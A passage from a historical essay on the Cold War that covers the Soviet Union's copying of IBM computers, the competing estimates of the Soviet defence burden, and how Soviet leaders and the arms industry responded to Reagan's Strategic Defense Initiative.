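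Copying the System/360 also committed the industry to large central computers just as the personal computer was arriving. Levin admits that the Unified System could not support a significant number of users at screens until 1985–87, when personal computers had already made it obsolete. One comparison, which has no clear source and should be treated with some caution, gives 51,000 Soviet personal computers made in 1987 against 8,668,000 American ones, or 170 times as many. Soviet plans were also small by American standards. According to Tech Monitor, the five-year plan called for 1.1 million computers by the end of 1990, with about 400,000 of them for 8 million pupils in the ninth and tenth grades. Janouch's *The Crisis in Soviet Computer Science* repeats a Moscow joke in which the Soviet government asks Japanese experts how far it lags behind Japan, and they answer that it will never catch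 up, though they had previously thought the lag was fifteen or twenty years.

### The case for copying

Engineers who worked on the Unified System have defended it. In *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, Levin objects to the word "copying", because his colleagues adopted an international standard and designed their own hardware to meet it. He argues that in 1967 nobody in the country was seriously trying to write an original operating system, which any new Soviet family of machines would have needed. With a finished prototype to follow, teams could also work on processors, disks and software at the same time.

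Users seem to have welcomed the Unified System. Przhijalkovskiy reports that its machines made up about 72 percent of Soviet computers by 1979. They came with six programming languages, a national repair service and staff training. From 1983 to 1988 customers bought 566 ES-1061s, more than the number of BESM-6s sold in sixteen years. These sales are weaker evidence of approval than they would be in a market, since customers had few alternatives, but the repair service and software were real improvements.

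Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister who had done as much as anyone to start the project to copy IBM, later said that of the two possible paths "we chose the wrong one". Cappiello thinks copying IBM drove some of the best people out of computing. Scientists had offered other plans, which Bodrova and Kalinov say the authorities ignored.

The copying is hard to blame for the lag. The 22-fold and 65-fold gaps already existed in 1968, before any Unified System machine had left a factory. Soviet designs would have had to use the same late and unreliable chips and would have faced the same funding cuts. The stronger criticism comes from the economist Joseph Berliner, whom Cappiello quotes. Berliner observed that borrowed technology offered Soviet leaders rapid technical progress without any change to the structure of the economy. Comparison with the West moved them to act in 1967, but they left the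 ministries, output plans and fixed prices as they were.

### How the lag reached the generals

The armed forces ran their own secret computer programmes and had opposed copying foreign models, partly because they thought it a security risk. Secrecy helped keep good electronics out of civilian hands. Valery Boldin, a conservative party official, later recalled that most Soviet electronics went to defence, "a completely closed sector".

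The military was falling behind as well. In *Soviet Computer Technology: Little Prospect for Catching Up*, written before 1985, CIA analysts expected no Soviet supercomputer until 1985 at the earliest, whereas an American company had delivered the first commercial one in 1976. Soviet magnetic disks were about a decade behind. The analysts thought these gaps would hold back missile defence, which needs very fast calculation, and large command networks, which must move a lot of data. They expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind throughout the 1980s.

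Some Soviet officers drew similar conclusions. General Makhmut Gareev, a military theorist who considered much of the standard Soviet work on strategy out of date, reportedly called for a national microelectronics programme. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff until 1984, believed that even a limited nuclear war would end in catastrophe. He therefore gave more importance to conventional weapons, which increasingly depended on electronics.

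Ogarkov reportedly went much further, telling the American journalist Leslie Gelb that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and perhaps a political one. Leese (2023) traces the remark to Gelb's recollection in 1992 of an off-the-record conversation in 1983, when Gelb was covering national security for the *New York Times*. Gelb told the story again in a piece excerpted in RealClearWorld's *Reagan's Cold War Victory a Myth* (2011), where he quoted Ogarkov as saying, "The Cold War is over, and you have won," and placed the meeting in the Soviet Defence Ministry in March 1983.

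Both versions come from Gelb, who first published the story in 1992, nine years after the meeting, when the outcome of the Cold War was known. Ogarkov was still alive and could have denied the story, though he may never have seen it. The exact words are best treated as Gelb's paraphrase.

The substance is easier to believe, because other officers connected weapons with the civilian economy. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, later defence minister, recalled that by April 1985 there was nothing left to invest in the economy and that the country needed more advanced technology. That spring Mikhail Gorbachev, the new party leader, began a programme to modernise civilian industry. *Gorbachev's Economy*, a 1988 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites a study whose editors thought the Soviet military had accepted the programme because it expected to benefit greatly in the long run. The RAND economist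 Abraham Becker compared the Soviet Union to a runner in the outer lane of a circular track, who has to run harder than the man on the inside just to stay level.

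## What the arms race cost the Soviet economy

Economists measure the cost of military rivalry by the defence burden, which is military spending as a share of national output. In the early 1980s the American burden was about 7 percent of gross national product. Estimates of the Soviet burden in the same decade ran from 3 to 25 percent. At 3 percent, the arms race would have put little strain on the Soviet economy. The highest estimate exceeds the 23 percent that Germany spent in 1939, the year it started the Second World War.

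### Why the burden was hard to measure

Through the 1970s and early 1980s, the published Soviet budget listed defence spending of 17 to 18 billion roubles a year. For 1980 that was 2.8 percent of GNP, a claim Harrison calls "a transparent lie" (*How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, 2003). The published figure covered mostly the running costs of the armed forces. Officials entered weapons purchases and military research under the heading of financing the national economy.

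Two insiders, Yuri Masliukov and Yevgeny Glubokov, later linked the false figures to arms control. Soviet diplomats kept proposing mutual cuts in military budgets, and a small published budget helped their case. Masliukov and Glubokov's account implies that the falsification began in 1963, but they also put spending in 1960 at 15.3 billion roubles, against the 9.3 billion published at the time, so Harrison thinks it began some years earlier. Stalin's government had also published false figures in the early 1930s to influence disarmament talks in Geneva.

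Two Soviet generals wrote that only four men knew the true total of military spending: the party's general secretary, the head of the government, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Gorbachev recalled that before he took over, even members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had no access to such figures. Most Soviet leaders could therefore feel the cost of the arms race only indirectly, through shortages elsewhere in the economy.

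Even an accurate total for military spending would not have shown what the arms race cost the economy, because planners set the prices. The armed forces paid for weapons in what economists call "heavy" roubles, which bought more than civilian ones because the state subsidised the arms factories. The economist Dmitri Steinberg, who questioned officials in Moscow in 1990 and 1991, calculated that the armed forces paid 34.2 billion roubles for weapons in 1988, while subsidies to the arms factories and their suppliers came to another 44.7 billion. The weapons therefore cost 2.3 times their price. CIA analysts, in *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* (1975), had reported no evidence of such subsidies.

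Similarly, the state could pay conscripts very little because they faced punishment if they left, so a large army looked cheap in roubles even though it kept millions of men out of factories and farms.

Scholars also disagreed about the size of Soviet output. Soviet statisticians left out most services, so the same defence spending is a larger share of their total than of GNP as Western countries count it. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan claimed that the CIA had estimated the Soviet economy at about three times its real size. Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, thinks the agency's figures were probably too high but finds little evidence for an error on that scale. Even a smaller error would matter, because if GNP was a fifth lower than analysts believed, defence spending estimated at 15 percent of GNP was really almost 19 percent.

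### The competing estimates

The CIA disregarded the official budget and made its own estimate. Analysts counted the missiles, tanks, ships and soldiers they could observe and estimated the rest. They multiplied each quantity by a price and added up the results. They had no Soviet price for much of the hardware, so they worked out what it would cost to make in the United States and converted the dollars into roubles, using a sample of goods whose prices they knew in both currencies.

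In 1975 this method gave a Soviet burden of 6 to 8 percent for 1973, about the same as the American one. The analysts thought their spending estimate was probably no more than 20 percent too low. Then a figure of 50 billion roubles for 1970, apparently from inside the Soviet system, reached the West. It was more than twice the CIA's own. The agency raised its estimate, but said it was already repricing the weapons and would have raised the estimate anyway. Two persistent critics, the former CIA employee William Lee and the economist Steven Rosefielde, did not believe this explanation, although their own totals ended up close to the agency's.

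The CIA's *Rubles* (1985), a set of papers prepared for the White House and NATO, estimated Soviet defence spending at about 14 percent of GNP, twice the American share. In constant prices, the Soviet share had stayed at 13 to 14 percent since 1965. In current prices, it had reached 14 to 16 percent by the early 1980s, because costs seemed to have risen faster in defence than elsewhere.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* (1989) compares four conflicting figures that appeared in the spring of 1989. The table adds the earlier estimates.

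| Who gave the figure | When | Share of GNP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published Soviet budget | For 1980 | 2.8% | Mostly running costs |
| American intelligence | 1975, for 1973 | 6–8% | Forces counted and priced |
| Konoplev report | Dated January 1981, for 1980 | 22–25% | Unauthenticated Soviet document |
| American intelligence | 1985 | 14% | Forces counted, new prices |
| Marshal Yazov, defence minister | March 1989 | 3% | Old official position |
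| American intelligence | April 1989 | 15–17% | Forces counted, new prices |
| Committee on the Present Danger | 16 May 1989 | 23–25% | Wider definition of defence |
| Gorbachev | 30 May 1989 | 9% | Revised Soviet budget |

Gorbachev's 9 percent matches a revised 1989 budget of 77.3 billion roubles, which included weapons and research. Heavy roubles may account for most of the gap between his figure and the American one. Adding Steinberg's figure of 44.7 billion roubles in hidden subsidy for 1988 gives 122 billion, or about 13 percent of GNP, though this is approximate because it combines two different years. Gorbachev later wrote that he had found the burden to be 20 percent when he took office, but Harrison can find no basis for that number.

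The Committee on the Present Danger, an American group that campaigned for a stronger defence, said that other estimates of Soviet defence spending omitted most military research, as well as pensions, parts of the space programme and the system for running a war. It was wrong about research, at least for the CIA's estimate, which put research, development and testing at about a fifth of the total. Whether to include pensions depends on how defence spending is defined, since they cost the state money but pay for past service rather than present forces.

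According to the Konoplev report, Soviet defence received 165.6 billion roubles in 1980, while the highest Western estimate was 107 billion. The report is a photocopy that the economist Peter Wiles received unsolicited in 1991 or 1992. It has a secrecy stamp, the date 7 January 1981 and the signature of Boris Konoplev, a provincial party chief. Harrison, who made the document public after Wiles's death, subtracted construction, pensions and rent for foreign bases, which international accounting rules exclude from defence spending. That left 138.1 billion roubles, or 22 to 25 percent of GNP, depending on how one values GNP.

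Harrison is wary of the document because its numbers are too neat for a real budget. Upkeep of the armed forces takes exactly 40 percent of the five-year total and weapons exactly 25 percent, and spending rises by exactly 6.36 billion roubles three years running. He suspects that the defence ministry gave Konoplev's staff only rough percentages, from which they worked back to roubles. Most of the excess over the revised Soviet figures is also in upkeep and construction, whereas most experts expected the hidden costs to be in weapons. He marked the document on four tests of authenticity and gave it 21 points out of 40, about what one would get "by tossing a coin". The document roughly agrees with the Committee's 23 to 25 percent, but both figures are doubtful, so the agreement does not confirm either.

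Of these estimates, about 15 percent is the safest for the 1980s. Critics examined the method behind it for years, and counting the subsidies brings the main Soviet alternative most of the way to that figure.

### The arithmetic of a smaller rival

Because the Soviet economy was smaller, the Soviet Union had to spend a larger share of its output on defence than the United States did to maintain similar forces. By a CIA estimate of 1984, Soviet output was 55 percent of the American level. If the United States spent 7 percent of its output on defence, matching that amount would have taken about 13 percent of Soviet output (7 ÷ 55).

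In fact the Soviet Union did more than match it. The CIA calculated that Soviet defence programmes in 1983 would have cost $235 billion at American prices, against American spending of $204 billion, so the Soviet effort was about 15 percent larger. Multiplying 7 by 1.15 gives 8.05, and 8.05 ÷ 55 is a little under 15 percent. In general:

Soviet burden = American burden × (Soviet spending ÷ American spending) ÷ (Soviet output ÷ American output)

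The result is close to the agency's own 14 percent, but partly by luck, because the calculation mixes different kinds of prices. The $235 billion values Soviet forces in dollars, so it counts a Soviet conscript at an American volunteer's pay. The 55 percent averages two comparisons of the economies, one in dollars and one in roubles. The 14 percent uses only rouble prices.

These choices make a large difference. The CIA put Soviet output in 1973 at 70 percent of American output when measured in dollars and 40 percent when measured in roubles. Countries tend to produce a lot of what is cheap at home, so each economy looks bigger at the other's prices. Using 70 percent in the formula gives a Soviet burden of 11.5 percent, while using 40 percent gives about 20 percent.

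CIA analysts warned against this kind of calculation in 1975 because "the Politburo spends rubles, not dollars, on defense." They valued the same Soviet forces at 10 percent of GNP in dollars and 7 percent in roubles. The formula is therefore a rough check on the size of the burden, too imprecise to distinguish between, say, 12 and 16 percent. It still shows why a smaller country has to give up a larger share of its output to match a larger one, whichever prices are used.

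It also suggests that about 13 of the 15 points of the burden came from matching the United States and the other two from exceeding it. The gap was widest in 1976, when Soviet programmes cost 50 percent more than American ones, measured in dollars. Dollar prices probably exaggerate this excess. Soviet generals could also point out that their forces faced the rest of NATO and China as well as the United States.

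### What the percentage leaves out

Planners could set how much cloth or cement the country produced, but many goods had both military and civilian uses. According to Harrison, the defence and investment budgets determined who received them, and households got whatever remained. If military spending rose while output and investment stayed the same, consumption had to fall by the same amount.

The burden also fell unevenly across industries. In 1985 the CIA estimated that military purchases took more than a quarter of all machinery output, although they made up no more than 7 percent of GNP. The armed forces used large amounts of the good-quality metals, precision machine tools and electronics that civilian industry needed to modernise. An arms plant might receive a special grade of steel ahead of a civilian factory that had been waiting for it.

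Defence also had first claim on people. One measure of the defence burden in circulation around 1970 was the military share of all research and development, put at about three-quarters. In *The Many Burdens of Defense in the Soviet Union*, written at the CIA at about that time, Greenslade lists this among six competing measures and warns against relying on any of them alone. He argues that the true cost of defence is whatever the country could have produced instead, and that in the Soviet economy this depended on where the resources went.

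Greenslade's example of a good transfer is Khrushchev's demobilisation of the mid-1950s. Soldiers left the army and a similar number of people went to plough new farmland in the east, which added far more to output than the cut had saved. Missile engineers would have been harder to move. Their institutes gave them reliable supplies, little interference from party officials and a customer who knew what he wanted, none of which they would have had in a civilian ministry. Greenslade therefore thought civilian industry could not make good use of many of them without a major reform. If he is right, defence did take the best people, but the rest of the economy lost less than that suggests.

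External discipline probably improved the arms industry more than any other part of the Soviet economy. In 1975, CIA analysts attributed the industry's better performance partly to the need to keep up with new Western weapons. Officers stationed in the factories could also refuse faulty products. The rivalry brought civilians some benefits too. The number of scientists and engineers with graduate degrees rose from 54,000 in 1950 to 298,000 in 1972, and the analysts doubted that the state would have trained them so fast without the military contest.

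Military competition with the West improved Soviet weapons but did little for other products. The state gave arms factories first claim on the best resources, and it could not extend this arrangement to the whole economy because not every factory can have priority.

### Whether the burden slowed growth

Soviet growth fell steadily from the 1960s, and military spending is one possible cause. In January 1964 the CIA said publicly that a rise of about a third in defence spending between 1959 and 1963 accounted for much of the slowdown.

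Economic theory gives only limited support to the idea that military spending makes growth keep falling. Harrison describes two simple cases. If the state pays for more weapons by cutting consumption, people are worse off from then on, but investment continues and the economy grows as before. If it cuts investment instead, growth slows for some years and then recovers once the stock of machines and buildings has adjusted to its smaller size, though output remains lower than it would have been. Studies of market economies have mostly found weak or inconsistent links between defence spending and growth.

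The timing also counts against the military explanation. Trachtenberg reports that CIA analysts had changed their minds about it by 1970. On their figures, the defence share fell from about 15 percent of GNP during the Korean War to about 9 percent in 1960–61 and then stayed there. The economy had grown quickly when the burden was heavier and slowed once it was lighter. Investment rose from about 23 percent of GNP in the late 1950s to about 27 percent by 1969, so defence had not crowded it out. One analyst called the burden something of a "bugaboo". These shares predate the agency's repricing, but the later series is nearly flat from 1965, so it doesn't show a rising burden that could explain falling growth either.

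For the 1975 CIA report, analysts simulated how the Soviet economy would have grown if defence had taken 6 percent of GNP every year from 1951 to 1971 and the savings had gone mainly into industry and construction. Annual growth rose from 6.1 to 6.4 percent, and GNP in 1971 was 5.5 percent larger. With a different equation relating labour and capital to output, growth rose only to 6.2 percent. The simulation used the old, low estimates of defence spending, so the true effect could be larger, but it would need to be many times larger to explain the slowdown.

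The best-known statistical test is by Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*. They compared Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 with that of other countries, allowing for differences in investment and human capital (roughly, education). Given its levels of both, the Soviet Union should have grown much faster. Its performance was the worst in the world by this standard, and it got worse over time. Easterly and Fischer found some evidence that defence "modestly contributed" to this poor performance. The working-paper version, *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1994), describes that evidence as tentative.

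Easterly and Fischer attribute most of the decline to falling returns on investment. The Soviet Union grew by adding machines faster than workers, but so did Japan and South Korea, whose growth held up much better. They argue that the Soviet Union had a lower elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily an economy can use machines in place of workers. When it is low, extra equipment soon stands idle because there is no one to run it. The 1975 CIA report estimated a low elasticity of 0.37 for the Soviet economy outside farming and services. By its figures, an additional rouble of capital there added 0.66 roubles to output in the early 1950s and 0.28 in the late 1960s.

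Other economists describe the same decline as a slowdown in productivity growth, meaning the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. In one of Easterly and Fischer's calculations, Soviet productivity growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in the 1950s to 0.8 percent in the 1960s, about zero in the 1970s and slightly below zero after 1980. Whether economists see falling productivity growth or falling returns to capital depends largely on how easily they assume machines can replace workers. Either way, the cause was how the command economy used its resources, and a smaller army would not have removed it.

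Beare, in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (2008), found an error in Easterly and Fischer's statistics and reported that correcting it changed their results substantially. They published a reply. The dispute is a reason not to put much weight on their exact estimates, including the modest effect of defence. The timing and the CIA's simulation do not depend on their work, and both suggest that defence was a secondary cause of the slowdown. The main gap in this evidence is that it does not account for the quality of people and materials. If the military took the best engineers, civilian productivity could suffer without any change in defence's share of GNP. Greenslade thought this plausible for the early 1960s, when missile programmes expanded suddenly, but expected such bottlenecks to ease with time, whereas growth kept falling.

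Harrison also considers a model in which the arms race makes the economy break down. The state must spend enough to replace old machines, keep the population loyal and deter attack. If the rival grows faster, the cost of deterrence rises until total output can no longer cover all three. He thinks the model makes the limits too rigid. Governments can usually get by with less for a long time, as Germany did during the Second World War. And the Soviet economy began to collapse in 1990, after Gorbachev had lowered his estimate of what deterrence required.

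### How far cost restrained the leaders

The 1975 CIA report contains the most direct challenge to the idea that the arms race constrained Soviet rulers. Its analysts concluded that the leaders "have not acted as though costs have been a major factor" in military decisions. The leaders kept funding weapons programmes through the farm and chemical industry crises of the early 1960s and the poor harvest of 1972. The analysts admitted having little direct evidence of what the leaders thought, so they inferred it from what the leaders did.

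Khrushchev was a partial exception. He cut defence spending by almost 3 percent a year in the late 1950s, which suited both his views on strategy and his wish to do more for consumers. He also said openly that the missile build-up of the early 1960s had taken money from housing and agriculture, although the CIA analysts thought his broken promises were mainly due to other causes.

Becker (1981), in *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, asks why the military budget had grown for two decades while the economy slowed. He points to the leadership's own priorities and a decision-making system that protected them, and doubts that foreign threats explain much of the growth. If he is right, much of the burden did not come from pressure to survive, since the leaders might have built many of the same weapons against a weaker opponent. Fear and ambition are as hard to separate here as they were under Stalin,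 but a government that wanted only to be safe could have stopped at matching the United States, and on the dollar figures the Soviet Union went well beyond that.

The 1975 finding is out of date in one respect. Its analysts believed that the defence burden was below 8 percent and falling, and they expected defence spending to keep growing comfortably. Instead, its growth slowed from about that time, from roughly 5 percent a year to 3 percent or less, and weapons purchases hardly grew. In 1985 the CIA was not sure why, but it suggested problems developing new weapons, transport bottlenecks and some decisions to put modernising industry ahead of buying arms. Only those decisions would show leaders responding to cost, and modernised factories would eventually have made better weapons too.

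Under Gorbachev, it was becoming harder to avoid choosing between military and civilian spending. The CIA expected the Soviet armed forces' planned modernisation to raise defence costs by as much as 4 percent a year for a decade, while the economy might grow by only 2 percent a year. At those rates, defence would rise from 14 percent of the economy to 17 percent by the mid-1990s. Gorbachev was also promising new machinery for civilian industry and more investment in food and energy.

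## The Strategic Defense Initiative and the Soviet response

An American programme begun in 1983 threatened to make the Soviet choice between weapons and civilian investment even harder. At the end of a televised speech on 23 March, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. He hoped to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", but he warned that the work might continue past the end of the century and ordered only a long-term research programme (Reagan, 1983, *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*).

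The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which many people called Star Wars. Yonas and Gibson (2016), in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, put the first five-year research plan at $25 billion. Gerold Yonas, a physicist who helped draw up the plan, became the programme's first chief scientist. His colleagues studied lasers, particle beams and interceptor rockets, some of which would be carried on satellites. According to the Center for History and New Media, the United States had spent more than $60 billion by the end of the century and had no working system.

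### Why a shield looked threatening

The United States and the Soviet Union each kept so many nuclear missiles that some would survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker's cities, so neither had a reason to strike first. A good missile defence would weaken this threat of retaliation, and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 the two governments had agreed to limit such defences.

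Even a poor missile shield could upset the nuclear balance, because it would be most useful to the side that attacked first. In a hypothetical example, a country has 10,000 warheads and its enemy can stop 80 percent of those that arrive. If the country fires them all, 2,000 get through, still enough to devastate the enemy. But if the enemy strikes first and destroys 9,000 warheads on the ground, the country can fire back only 1,000, and 200 get through.

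Reagan conceded in the speech that defences paired with offensive weapons could look aggressive. Podvig points out in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* that American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences, which they thought would do little against a full American attack but might blunt a weakened one. The United States was also about to station missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet targets at very short notice, so Soviet officials saw the shield as part of a plan to overturn the balance.

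Some in the Soviet Union feared that the new weapons could attack as well as defend. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative*, argues that historians have neglected this fear. An orbiting laser that could burn through a missile might also set fire to a city, with no useful warning. Gorbachev made this point in a letter to Reagan in June 1985, and added that each side had to judge a weapon by what it could do, not by its stated purpose. That year two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated that a laser system strong enough for missile defence could burn cities in minutes each. Physicists who briefed the State Department in March 1986 agreed that such weapons were possible, but thought nuclear missiles would destroy cities much more effectively. American diplomats therefore saw no need to limit the lasers.

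### The claim that SDI broke the Soviet Union

Many people credit SDI with winning the Cold War, or nearly winning it. Podvig lists Peter Schweizer's book *Victory* (1994) and articles by Andrew Busch and Grover Norquist among the works that credit American pressure with the Soviet defeat. The historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote that SDI "may well have pushed them over the edge". Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, reportedly called it "the greatest sting operation in history". A former official who had briefed Reagan on SDI's effect on the Kremlin stands by his description of it as a "bullet between the eyes" in *The Star Wars Enigma* (2006), a review in American Thinker of a book by Nigel Hey. Hey himself thought that SDI had contributed but that nobody could measure by how much.

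Some writers argue that the Soviet government ruined itself by trying to build its own missile shield. Others argue that the prospect of a race to build one frightened Soviet leaders into concessions or reform, however little they spent. Historians can check the first claim against budgets and flight records, but the second depends on what a few men thought.

### How the arms industry used the proposal

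For a long time, the evidence from the Soviet side consisted mostly of memoirs that contradicted one another. Podvig's study uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a missile engineer who advised the party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990 and kept copies of official documents and his own notes. The journalist David Hoffman found the papers in the Hoover Institution's archive.

Soviet leaders denounced Reagan's speech at once, but officials were slow to act on it. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated the weapons ministries, scheduled about twenty meetings for the third quarter of 1983, none of them on the American plan. It did ask a group of scientists, officers and industry officials under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess beam weapons. The group concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000.

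The Soviet Union had already tried to develop a laser that could destroy warheads, but its Terra-3 programme ended in 1978 without success. Nikolai Basov, the Nobel laureate behind the programme, reportedly said it had at least established that "nobody can shoot down a ballistic missile by a laser beam".

The defence industry asked for money despite these doubts. The sceptical reports still recommended more research, which probably helped the ministries argue their case. M. I. Gerasev, of the Soviet institute for the study of the United States and Canada, remembered "zealots" who arrived with projects "expecting to be showered with funds".

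On 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two large programmes. The first, D-20, covered ground-based defences, including the missile defence system around Moscow, and went to the Ministry of Radio Industry. The second, SK-1000, covered space weapons and anti-satellite weapons, and went to the Ministry of General Machine Building, which built missiles and spacecraft. The government wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a shield, but did not commit itself to building one.

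SK-1000 included nearly every Soviet satellite and space launcher then in development, as well as the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the industry bundled them to secure more reliable funding. American competition therefore strengthened the ministries with the most to gain from an arms race. Officials who worried about the dangers of missile defence had no alternative to offer Gorbachev in 1985.

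### Geneva and Reykjavik

Gorbachev met Reagan in Geneva in November 1985 and in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, and pressed him on missile defence both times. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* presents four of the Kataev papers that officials drafted before the second meeting. According to one, Soviet research on ground-based defences was about equal to the American effort, but research on space-based defences was four to five years behind, partly because Soviet optical sensors, gyroscopes and small, fast computers were of poor quality. The lag in electronics had thus become a matter for arms negotiators.

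The same paper projected that full deployment in space would come after 2010 and admitted that some of its information about American weapons might be exaggerated. Holloway notes that the four papers contain little technical criticism of SDI, although the Velikhov commission had supplied much of the material for comparison.

In Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered Reagan a halving of long-range nuclear weapons and the removal of all medium-range missiles from Europe, and by the last session the two men were discussing abolishing all nuclear weapons. In return, Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused. "It's laboratory or goodbye," Gorbachev told him, and they parted without an agreement. According to a paper prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency, Soviet spokesmen said afterwards that they had never asked Reagan to give up the programme, only to keep it within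 the limits of the ABM Treaty.

Podvig rejects the view that Gorbachev made his offers in order to stop SDI, because he finds no document in which Soviet officials considered trading missiles for limits on it. They were ready to postpone reductions until the Americans changed their minds. Gorbachev wanted the reductions anyway, but a shorter article by Podvig (2013) describes an arms industry that told him the country could not cut its missiles while SDI continued. The industry was serving its own interests, but its argument had some merit. In the example above, a country that halves its 10,000 warheads and then suffers the same attack has 500 left to fire, and only 100 get through the shield.

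On this reading, Gorbachev was asking Reagan to help him restrain the Soviet ministries. He could also have wanted American limits because SDI worried him.

### Skif-DM and the cheaper answer

Skif, begun in 1976, was a project to put a laser in orbit that could destroy satellites. By 1984 its engineers still had no laser suitable for use in space. The July 1985 decision ordered them to launch a spacecraft as early as 1986, even though it would be little more than a mock-up. Westwick describes this craft, Skif-DM, as 37 metres long and weighing 80 tonnes. It was too big for the nose of the new Energiya rocket, so engineers strapped it to the side.

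Engineers had meanwhile added equipment to the mock-up, including targets that it would release and track with a radar and a low-power laser. In February 1987 officials cancelled those experiments, because a weapons test in orbit would have undercut Gorbachev's campaign to ban such tests. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. The rocket worked when it launched on 15 May 1987, but the spacecraft fell into the Pacific instead of reaching orbit because of an error in its guidance system. By September all work on the spacecraft's successor had stopped.

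von Hippel (2014), in *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race*, a reply to readers of Physics Today, thinks this was the end of the Soviet effort to build lasers in space. Podvig likewise finds no sign that work on beam weapons under SK-1000 continued after 1987. Westwick mentions a Soviet test of an X-ray laser late that year, so research on at least one beam weapon may have lasted longer.

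Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the armed forces and the defence industry to speed up work on defeating an American missile shield. This led to two programmes, which the leadership approved in the summer of 1987. Under Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), engineers studied how to get missiles past the defences by burning the engines faster so that lasers had less time to hit them, spinning the missile so that no one spot overheated, or releasing more decoys. One design replaced the single second stage of the heavy R-36M2 missile with eight smaller ones, so that a defender would face eight targets early in the flight. The other programme, Kontseptsiya-R, consisted largely of weapons for destroying the satellites that a shield would depend on.

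These countermeasures used mostly proven technology. A Soviet estimate that Podvig found put the cost of Kontseptsiya-R at about 5 percent of D-20's and less than 1 percent of SK-1000's. The comparison with D-20 is fairer, because SK-1000 included most of the Soviet space programme, much of which had nothing to do with missile defence.

Podvig argues that the countermeasures gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI. The dates do not fit this argument perfectly, because Gorbachev separated the talks on medium-range missiles from the dispute over SDI in early 1987, some months before the government approved either programme. But a memo that Podvig dates to 27 January had already examined several scenarios, including one in which both sides halved their missiles and the Americans then abandoned every treaty. Gorbachev therefore probably knew in outline how the Soviet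 Union could respond to SDI before he separated the talks.

Another explanation credits the change in policy to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident. Gorbachev freed him from internal exile in December 1986, and at a Moscow forum in February 1987 he criticised both SDI and the Soviet insistence on linking it to arms cuts. Westwick doubts that one speech changed the policy. The change was also smaller than it is sometimes made out to be, because Soviet negotiators went on linking SDI to cuts in long-range weapons until 1989, when Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, dropped the link without approval from the agencies that usually set Soviet positions in arms talks.

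In December 1987, in Washington, Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished their countries' land-based medium-range missiles. When Reagan said he meant to deploy SDI, Gorbachev replied, "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work." The treaty also removed part of the reason for Soviet missile defence, because the designers of the Moscow system had meant it to intercept up to 35 of the American Pershing II missiles that the treaty abolished.

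### What the response cost

If SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union, expensive new Soviet projects should have begun after 1983. Podvig's study traces the origin and fate of the main projects.

| Project | Purpose | Origin | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 | Missile defence of Moscow | Approved 1978 | Experimental service, December 1989 |
| Skif | Laser in orbit against satellites | 1976 | Mock-up lost at launch, May 1987 |
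| Kaskad | Interceptors in orbit against satellites | 1976 | No flight test |
| IS-MU | Upgraded ground-launched satellite killer | By 1984 | In service, April 1991 |
| Kontakt | Anti-satellite missile fired from a fighter aircraft | November 1984 | No flight test |
| Kamin | Space mines | 1985 | No flight test |
| Naryad-V | Satellite killer on a silo-based missile | 1985 | One test flight, November 1990 |
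| Albatros | Gliding warhead to evade defences | 1987 | Two test flights in 1990 |

The most expensive items, the Moscow system and the Energiya rocket with its space shuttle Buran, were under way long before Reagan's speech. The government approved the Kontakt anti-satellite weapon after the speech, but it did so two weeks after an American test of a similar weapon unrelated to SDI. Most of the other projects never got beyond paper research, and those that did were among the cheapest. Podvig concludes that the response did not measurably add to the already heavy defence burden.

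Official figures for particular programmes are too unreliable to check this against, so he judged the programmes' size by hardware built and tests flown. This method would detect a crash programme to build a shield, but it could miss laboratories that employed many scarce specialists and produced nothing that flew. General Gareev, the military theorist, said in 1998 that the Soviet Union had spent "tens of times more resources" on such programmes than the Americans. He also said that it had successfully tested an X-ray laser in the 1970s and was ahead in the field. The paper prepared before Reykjavik, however, dates the first Soviet tests to 1980 and puts the Americans in the lead. Gareev's ratio is not reliable, but if he was right that the heavy spending began in the 1970s, SDI could not have caused it.

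Kataev's collection is also only one archive, from a man who worked in the party's defence industry department. He would have seen a large new missile shield programme, so its absence from his papers is strong evidence that there was none. He was less well placed to know how the finance ministry or Gorbachev's economic advisers viewed SDI.

The papers are good evidence of how the industry used SDI to get what it wanted. The bureau that designed Albatros was the only missile bureau without an intercontinental missile in development, and it presented its glider as a way to get past American missile defences. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to end the IS-MU project as a gesture in the arms talks, but the industry kept it going by arguing that the country would need it against American satellites. SDI gave designers a new reason to build missiles, although some of its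 advocates had predicted that it would persuade the Soviet government to stop investing in them. A version of the Albatros glider flew again in 2004 as part of Russia's response to a later American missile defence plan.

### Fear apart from spending

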